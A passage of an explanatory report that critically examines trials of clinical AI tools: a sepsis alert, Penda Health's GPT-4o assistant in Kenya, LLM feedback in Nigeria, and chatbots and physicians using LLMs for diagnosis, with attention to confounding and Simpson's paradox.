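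The drawback of this design, as the table shows, is that most patients without the alert come from early in the trial and most patients with it come from late in the trial. Anything else that changes over those months will distort the unadjusted comparison, so the analysis always needs to account for time.

Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues' *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (2021) explains how the trial's size was chosen. In a year of earlier records, 3.13% of ward patients died in hospital within 90 days. The rule would have fired for 18.3% of patients, of whom 8.16% died. Their deaths made up 1.49 percentage points of the 3.13% (0.183 × 8.16). The planners assumed that 90% of these deaths were among patients with sepsis, and that earlier treatment would prevent half of them. Overall mortality would fall by 0.67 points, to 2.46%. The trial needed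 65,250 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Expecting to prevent half of the sepsis deaths in this group was ambitious, since the alert only prompts staff to look at a patient and leaves the treatment to them.

### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

In the trial, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died on wards with visible alerts, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards without them, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials. These unadjusted rates show no benefit, but after adjustment the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93). HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported the adjusted result as the trial's finding.

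Both results can be correct. In this invented example, mortality without the alert is 2.5% in the early period and 3.7% in the late period. The alert cuts deaths by 15% in both periods. There are 20,000 patients with the alert and 20,000 without it. Three-quarters of the patients without the alert arrive in the early period, while three-quarters of those with it arrive in the late period.

| | Without the alert | With the alert |
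|---|---|---|
| Early patients | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Early deaths | 375 (2.5%) | 106 (2.1%) |
| Late patients | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Late deaths | 185 (3.7%) | 472 (3.1%) |
| All deaths | 560 (2.8%) | 578 (2.9%) |

The alert saves lives in both periods, but the group that has it has a slightly higher death rate overall because most of its patients arrived in the period with higher mortality. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each period shows the true 15% reduction in mortality.

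The example also shows why the adjusted result should be interpreted cautiously. The overall rates would also be 2.8% and 2.9% if the alert did nothing and mortality rose only from about 2.76% to 2.94%. Because both situations produce the same totals, the conclusion depends on how well the researchers can estimate what mortality would have been without the alert at each stage of the trial. That might be fairly easy in an ordinary two-year period, but the world was in a pandemic five months after SCREEN began.

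COVID-19 affected some wards more than others. Some became intensive care units, and the researchers excluded them during that time. Others took in patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, and the planners expected COVID-19 patients to be over-represented in the alert group because more wards had the alert by then. Two wards could therefore have very different patients in the same month, which weakens the same-period comparison between wards that a stepped-wedge trial relies on most. The planned analysis included terms for hospital, ward, period and whether the ward was a COVID-19 ward. The planners specified these terms before they saw the results, so they did not pick the model that gave the most favourable answer.

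If the adjusted result is right, about 3.7% of patients on the alert wards would have died without the alert, compared with the 3.1% who died on the other wards. The pandemic could plausibly explain that gap. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% in the other group. This difference alone would account for the gap if the death rate for COVID-19 patients was about nine percentage points higher than for other patients, which is believable for people hospitalized with the disease in 2020 and 2021. The alert group also had more patients with weakened immune systems (22.7% compared with 15.8%).

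The rule fired for a smaller share of patients on alert wards (14.6%) than on silent wards (17.6%), although the alert group appeared sicker and sicker patients should trigger it more often. Staff may have recorded vital signs differently once they knew an alert would follow, or the alert group may not have been as much sicker as it appeared. In the second case, the adjustment would exaggerate the benefit.

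The confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, because it is calculated on the assumption that the statistical model is right. SCREEN is better evidence than any of the non-randomized studies, and it makes some reduction in deaths more likely, but the figure of 15% is much less certain.

### Changes in treatment and possible harms

Staff responded to the alerts. Nurses acknowledged 73% of them on the alert wards and doctors 72%. About 12% to 13% also received an acknowledgement in the control group, probably because some patients moved to wards with visible alerts, and this mixing would make any real effect look smaller. The following process measures are for patients who met the rule:

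| Care after an alert | Visible alert | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blood lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen, and doctors use it to judge how severe sepsis is. These changes are in the intended direction, but they look small beside the reported fall in deaths. Critical Care Reviews gives one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in total, which is three for every 100 patients who triggered a visible alert. Among those 100 patients, about eight more received early fluids and nine more received new antibiotics than on the silent wards. If the alerts prevented three deaths, either these few extra treatments were remarkably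 effective or the alerts helped in ways the table doesn't record, such as closer observation or earlier antibiotics for people who would have had them anyway.

The wards also received more than the visible alert. Staff had training before their ward switched over, and managers had a dashboard showing how quickly nurses and doctors responded, with targets of 15 and 30 minutes. Arabi and colleagues counted all of this as the intervention. A hospital that installs the rule without the training and follow-up should not expect the same result.

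Several outcomes were worse with the alert. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest occurred for 1.0% of patients with the alert and 0.6% without it (adjusted odds ratio 1.24, interval 1.02 to 1.50). More patients started kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (4.5% compared with 3.6%; adjusted odds ratio 1.20, interval 1.11 to 1.31). More also had *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic use (0.6% compared with 0.5%; 1.30, interval 1.03 to 1.65). However, fewer patients acquired bacteria resistant to several drugs (0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.99), and after adjustment fewer needed drugs to raise their blood pressure.

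The bowel infections are plausibly linked to the alert. Arabi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which antibiotic use and *C. difficile* infections both rose after a hospital introduced a sepsis alert. The emergency calls are harder to interpret. HealthManagement's article *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes that more calls may not mean more cardiac arrests, since staff on alert wards might have called for help more readily. For kidney replacement, COVID-19 is an obvious possible explanation, because it can cause kidney failure and the alert group had more than twice the share of COVID-19 patients. But this would mean the adjustment failed to remove the pandemic's effect on kidney replacement, and it may then have failed for deaths as well.

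## An LLM assistant in Kenyan clinics: better notes, no detected change in treatment failure

A sepsis alert covers one condition, but a primary care clinician may see a child with a cough, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain in the same hour. An LLM can comment on all three because it works from ordinary written notes. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built an LLM into its medical records and taken part in two large studies of it. In the first, physicians who read the notes found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. The second measured whether treatment failed less often for patients whose clinicians had the tool.

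### How AI Consult works

The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so a clinician who was confident but wrong was unlikely to ask for advice.

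Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to check visits automatically, as described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can then continue without changing anything. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because clinicians find it awkward to change a plan after explaining it to the patient, so the advice has to arrive quickly.

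OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, but the patient's blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The tool flagged that the diagnosis did not mention anaemia, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record.

### Fewer errors in physicians' ratings

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven weeks of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7%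 to 18%).

These are large improvements for a tool that only comments on notes. They amount to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But when Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of those who answered were not feeling better in the group without the tool, compared with 3.8% in the group with it. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Even so, most patients evidently recovered despite what the physicians considered errors.

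The UCSF commentary *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the high starting error rate and the unusual rating method may have inflated the improvement. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. This could have biased the comparison, whereas disagreement alone would not favour either group. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

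Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect measure of quality. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who want an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, whether or not they need it. Counting further visits as failures could therefore hide an improvement in prescribing.

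### The trial and its two opposite results

The trial ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025, starting four days after the first study ended. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it with money from the Gates Foundation. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients, seen by 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events met this definition. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

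Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The crude odds ratio is about 1.08, or 8% higher odds of failure with the tool, but the ratio adjusted for clinic and clinical officer was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), or 23% lower odds.

The two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The earlier study had divided clinicians evenly within each clinic, but in the trial, most of a clinic's officers could end up in the same group. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool and 401 saw officers without it. The numbers were 329 and 24 at Kawangware, but 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients saw officers with the tool, the crude comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

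In this invented example with two clinics, the tool prevents a fifth of failures at both:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at clinic A | 2,500 | 625 |
| Failures at clinic A | 25 (1.0%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Patients at clinic B | 2,500 | 4,375 |
| Failures at clinic B | 75 (3.0%) | 105 (2.4%) |
| All failures | 100 (2.0%) | 110 (2.2%) |

The overall rates match those in the trial. The reversal is Simpson's paradox, as in the example for the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts, but with clinics instead of time periods.

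The adjustment is easier to trust here than in SCREEN. Both groups worked at the same clinics during the same months, so the researchers did not have to estimate how a pandemic had changed the death rate. But with 103 officers at 16 clinics, comparisons within a clinic may depend on one or two people. The statistical model also accounted for differences between officers, which reduces the influence of any officer who saw many patients and had many treatment failures. A few such officers may partly explain the reversal.

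The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. The analysis pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

### What the interval rules out

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, and the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 just excludes an effect that large. Two other analyses, one with more adjustments and one that pooled the clinics, gave intervals that reach 0.50. The main interval also includes an 8% increase in the odds of failure.

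Agweyu and colleagues also report the result as between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest. It would be modest as a share of all patients, since about 98% do not experience treatment failure anyway, but the tool could still be preventing anywhere from none to nearly half of the failures.

Short summaries of the trial often leave out this uncertainty. The paper's abstract says that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a stronger claim than the data support. NPR reported a 23% decrease and said it was not statistically significant because failures were so rare, which makes the decrease sound real but unproven. The abstract also calls the tool safe, although the paper says that the trial, in which only six patients died, was too small to detect rare harms.

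If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and failures fell in proportion to errors, the 13% reduction in treatment errors in the first study would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The benefit could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, but it could also be smaller, because many failures probably have nothing to do with errors. Detecting a 13% reduction in failures would take about 130,000 patients, by a rough calculation that allows for clustering as the trial's planners did. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000.

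The trial had limited precision because Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a very large effect. They partly blame a lower-than-expected failure rate, but they had planned for 2% without the tool and observed 2.0%.

### From the alert to the prescription

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts. It judged about 92% safe and appropriate, either definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%), and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These figures cover only the alerts that appeared, so they don't show how many serious problems the tool missed.

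Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these 1,000 encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of encounters. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 encounters, so they had followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 with unjustified decisions. The panel approved of most of the advice, so it probably objected mainly to what the officers had left out.

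The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 encounters, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the more specific measures of care showed no clear difference:

| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
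| Malaria drugs despite a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

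Some of these groups are too small to show much, but the count of blood pressure diagnoses is large enough that its interval excludes anything more than a slight increase with the tool. A treatment plan also includes advice, referrals and follow-up, so plans can improve without any change in these measures. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The researchers chose that comparison after the trial, and the 4 cents does not cover the cost of building and maintaining the software.

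### How clinicians respond to the advice

Clinicians often didn't act on the tool's advice before the trial either. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had consulted the tool's first version. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. Clinicians acted on 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient, but on 58% of the advice that reviewers considered harmful.

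Part of that alarming contrast may come from how the reviewers counted. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to correct an error, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician who left that treatment in place would appear to have followed harmful advice, despite changing nothing.

Penda has shown that coaching can help clinicians act on the tool's alerts. In the first month of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether clinicians could see the alerts or the software only recorded them. Managers then gave clinicians individual feedback, told them how they compared with colleagues and recruited enthusiastic users to help the others. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the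 tool in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% lower in the weeks with coaching.

The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to test it under routine conditions. OpenAI had said of the earlier study that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". If the panel was right that 92% of the alerts were sound, the trial's figures fit that claim, because a perfect model would have corrected only the other 8%, while officers fully followed fewer than one alert in five.

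### Why better ratings may not have reached patients

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that get better without treatment. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. A better plan for a cold is unlikely to change the patient's outcome. Penda's telephone survey also suggests that most rated errors had little effect on short-term recovery.

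The patients who could benefit most are rare. Two patients died during the 2025 study after visits in which the tool had identified danger. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool, so the red alerts were hidden. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen; the alerts recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. If a tool prevented one such death in every 20,000 visits, it would be well worth 4 cents a visit, but a trial of this size would not detect the benefit.

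Fourteen days is also a short time to see the benefit of treating anaemia, diabetes or high blood pressure. For high blood pressure, though, longer follow-up would probably not have shown a benefit, because officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose it or start treatment than officers without it.

The officers without the tool may also have learned from it. All the clinics had used the first version in 2024, and half of the clinicians in the 2025 study had used the second version until days before the trial. Among clinicians who could see the alerts in that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. If those lessons lasted, some of the tool's benefit would have reached patients in both groups. Officers at the same clinic could also share what they learned.

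Among outside experts, Jonathan Chen of Stanford University told NPR that the study was important because it went beyond simulated tests, but he was most excited about AI that could save clinicians time and let them see more patients. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so there is no sign yet that the tool saves time. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continued oversight.

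The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a note might include a sensible plan that the patient never heard about. Although the panel did not know which group a note came from, it could not check the note against the consultation. To find out whether a better note reflects better care, researchers need an assessment from someone who has examined the same patient.

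### A second test in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested LLM feedback on care plans at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with three years of training examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from an LLM. A clinic physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers did not treat the patients, so the study measured the quality of their decisions and not patients' recovery.

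After seeing the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. For 95% of patients, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

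Academic physicians read the records of 59 of these patients and found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans than of the originals, by about 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients found no significant difference. The sample is small, and the researchers chose patients whose original plans seemed harmful or whose ratings had changed a lot. But the result suggests that the Kenyan ratings, which also came from physicians reading notes, may overstate how much care improved.

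The academic physicians may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the LLM had prompted the health workers to treat. The academic physicians had more training and may have given more weight to future strokes and heart attacks. The physicians at the clinic may have doubted that these patients would stay on treatment.

The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection, which gave them a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. With the LLM's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. They also added 27 anaemia tests, but only one (about 4%) was positive, whereas testing everyone with symptoms found anaemia in 11%. Treatment for the three conditions matched the test results no better than before. In one case, the LLM advised making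 sure that a malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drugs.

The LLM made almost four recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's own, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful advice. When given the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, the LLM gave somewhat better advice on tests but still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

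Agreement with a physician is an imperfect standard. The Kano physicians ordered no test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia, so some advice that differed from their plans may have been right. The share of useful advice in Kano also can't be compared directly with the 92% in Kenya, which covers only advice linked to red alerts. Still, the Kano results make it harder to attribute the Kenyan result to officers ignoring good advice. If a physician who had examined the Kenyan patients would have rejected a good part of the advice, persuading officers to follow more of it might improve the ratings of their notes without helping many more patients.

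## Medical chatbots and the people who consult them

Penda's AI Consult worked from notes a clinician had already written. But someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention, and then judge the answer without medical training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much getting the right answer depends on that exchange.

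### An experiment with 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

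Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers registered this part of the study in advance and later added tests in which each model received the full text of the scenario and answered the same questions alone.

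| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a person | Chose the best action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group named one in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13). All the groups chose the best course of action about 43% of the time. People tended to underestimate how serious the problem was, with or without a chatbot.

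The study compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which gave the control group easy access to good information. The chatbots were no better for deciding where to seek care, and worse for working out what might be wrong. They might still be better than no help at all, which the study did not test.

The drop from 95% for the models alone to under 34.5% for people using them probably exaggerates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. The gap there was smaller, with the models averaging 56.3% alone and people using them reaching at most 44.2%.

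### What people left out and what they ignored

When a person described the case, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, a loss of roughly a quarter of their correct answers. Participants then left out about half of the remaining correct answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

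A single missing detail could change a chatbot's advice. Two people told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of a bleed around the brain and something a doctor would have asked about. The researchers nevertheless present the different advice as a sign of how inconsistent the models are.

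Newer models also often fail to request missing information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that unfold over several messages. When the right next step was to request more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, even with a short guiding instruction. A chatbot that relies on patients to volunteer the important detail has much the same weakness as a tutoring program that relies on struggling students to ask for help.

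It would be unfair to blame participants for every suggestion they ignored, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some relied on the model's tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made obvious mistakes, such as recommending in one conversation that the user call part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

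Users did not seem to notice that the chatbot had failed to help. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they did worse at identifying the condition. The health workers in Kano were similarly positive about advice that had not measurably improved their care plans.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

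Developers commonly test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions on the conditions in their scenarios, to see whether a model's exam score on a topic predicted how well people did with that model on the same topic. Exam scores were largely unrelated to people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Some topics had very few questions (six for tinnitus, ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect, but the exam scores did not reliably predict how people would do.

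An exam question also leaves out the patient's part of the work, which is turning vague complaints into a clear description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this omission the "preformulation gap". One possible remedy is to have a second LLM play the patient, which is far cheaper than recruiting people.

The Oxford team also tested the three models with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each model. The simulated patients chose the best action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed.

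A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. If it did so perfectly, people would score ten points higher on any scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher. People scored only two or three points higher when choosing an action, and their scores for naming a condition had no relationship to the simulated patients' scores. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but they give developers no reason to trust the simulation in place of people.

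More realistic simulated patients may do better. The dataset *MTDiag* (2026) uses a model trained on messages that real people sent to ChatGPT, so that its patients write as vaguely and incompletely as people do. But a simulated patient also has to ignore good advice about as often as a real one, and only a comparison with real users can establish whether it does.

Tests on written cases can be unreliable even when no user is involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases in 16 variations. The product recommended less urgent care than patients needed in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tested five leading models on similar cases and found that the failure rate depended partly on the test's format.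 The 52% figure may therefore be too high or too low for people who describe their symptoms in their own words.

### Doctors who had GPT-4 and did no better

Medical training does not solve the problem by itself. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, each physician listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

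The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It outscored the doctors who worked without it by 16 points, with a wide interval of 2 to 30 because the researchers ran the model only three times on each case.

GPT-4 had some advantages when it worked alone. The researchers pasted in the whole case, which clinicians had already summarized, and used a prompt refined over several attempts. The doctors got no training in writing prompts. They may have asked narrower questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. The review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

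The same group found a benefit in a second trial, which tested how doctors manage patients rather than how they diagnose them. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomized 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

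Training and interface can't explain much of the contrast, since both trials used the ordinary ChatGPT website and the second added only basic instruction and technical support. The tasks differed more, because the management questions had many acceptable answers and doctors earned points for each reasonable consideration without losing any for wrong ones. Doctors could therefore raise their scores by adding the model's ideas to their own, whereas a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis has to abandon it. Longer answers also scored higher, and the benefit shrank to 3.7 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

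This explanation is incomplete, because the second trial included some questions about diagnosis, and doctors with GPT-4 did better on those too. The two trials' results may be consistent, since the first trial was smaller and its confidence interval includes a benefit of 6.5 points.

### Gains from a different way of working

Later trials changed how doctors received the advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, a response to the 2024 result, tested a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the custom version, depending on how they worked with it.

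*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance that did not require users to write a prompt. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, worked through complex written cases. Those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The group without AI had no other resources to consult, so it was easier to outperform than the comparison group in the 2024 trial.

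GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so doctors using it still lost much of its advantage. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and had the model's correct answer on the screen, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. The cause here was that doctors often didn't adopt the model's answer when it was right.

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
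| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Each trial marked answers in its own way, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

Training may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4% with an LLM, compared with 42.6% without one. Those figures compare trained doctors with and without the model, so they don't show how much the course contributed.

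An interface that makes doctors more willing to accept a model's suggestions is risky unless the model is rarely wrong. In the kidney trial, doctors changed only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one after seeing the model's suggestion. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, included some wrong answers from the model without warning participants, and found that doctors relied on advice they should have rejected.

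### Written cases, older models and no repetition yet

None of these studies measured whether a patient recovered. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a trial that used simulated consultations with invented patients, came closer to practice. Doctors gave a correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without it.

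The volunteers in the Oxford study were not ill. They earned £2.25 each and worked from a written description of a case. Real patients know far more about their symptoms and have a stronger reason to get the answer right, but they may be frightened or in pain, and nobody has written out the relevant facts for them. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse than the volunteers.

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concluded from the Oxford study and the ChatGPT Health test that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The Oxford results support his advice on diagnosis better than his advice on triage, since people who searched the web were no better than chatbot users at deciding where to seek care.

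GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are far behind the models of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but did not know whether the people using them would benefit. A model that asked better questions and made fewer wrong suggestions would address the failures they observed. The kidney trial gives some reason to doubt that users would benefit, because doctors left much of GPT-5's advantage unused even when they did not have to describe the case.

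No published study appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with models from 2026. The nearest equivalent is a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which finished in July 2025 but does not seem to have published results. According to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, the trial compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. It also recorded each person's first guess without help, which would show whether a chatbot is better than no help, something the Oxford study could not show. A new trial would also need to define its control group carefully, because many people who search for their symptoms today read an LLM's answer, whereas AI-written summaries were still uncommon in search results in 2024.

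## Predictive policing: crime forecasts in Shreveport, Philadelphia and Los Angeles

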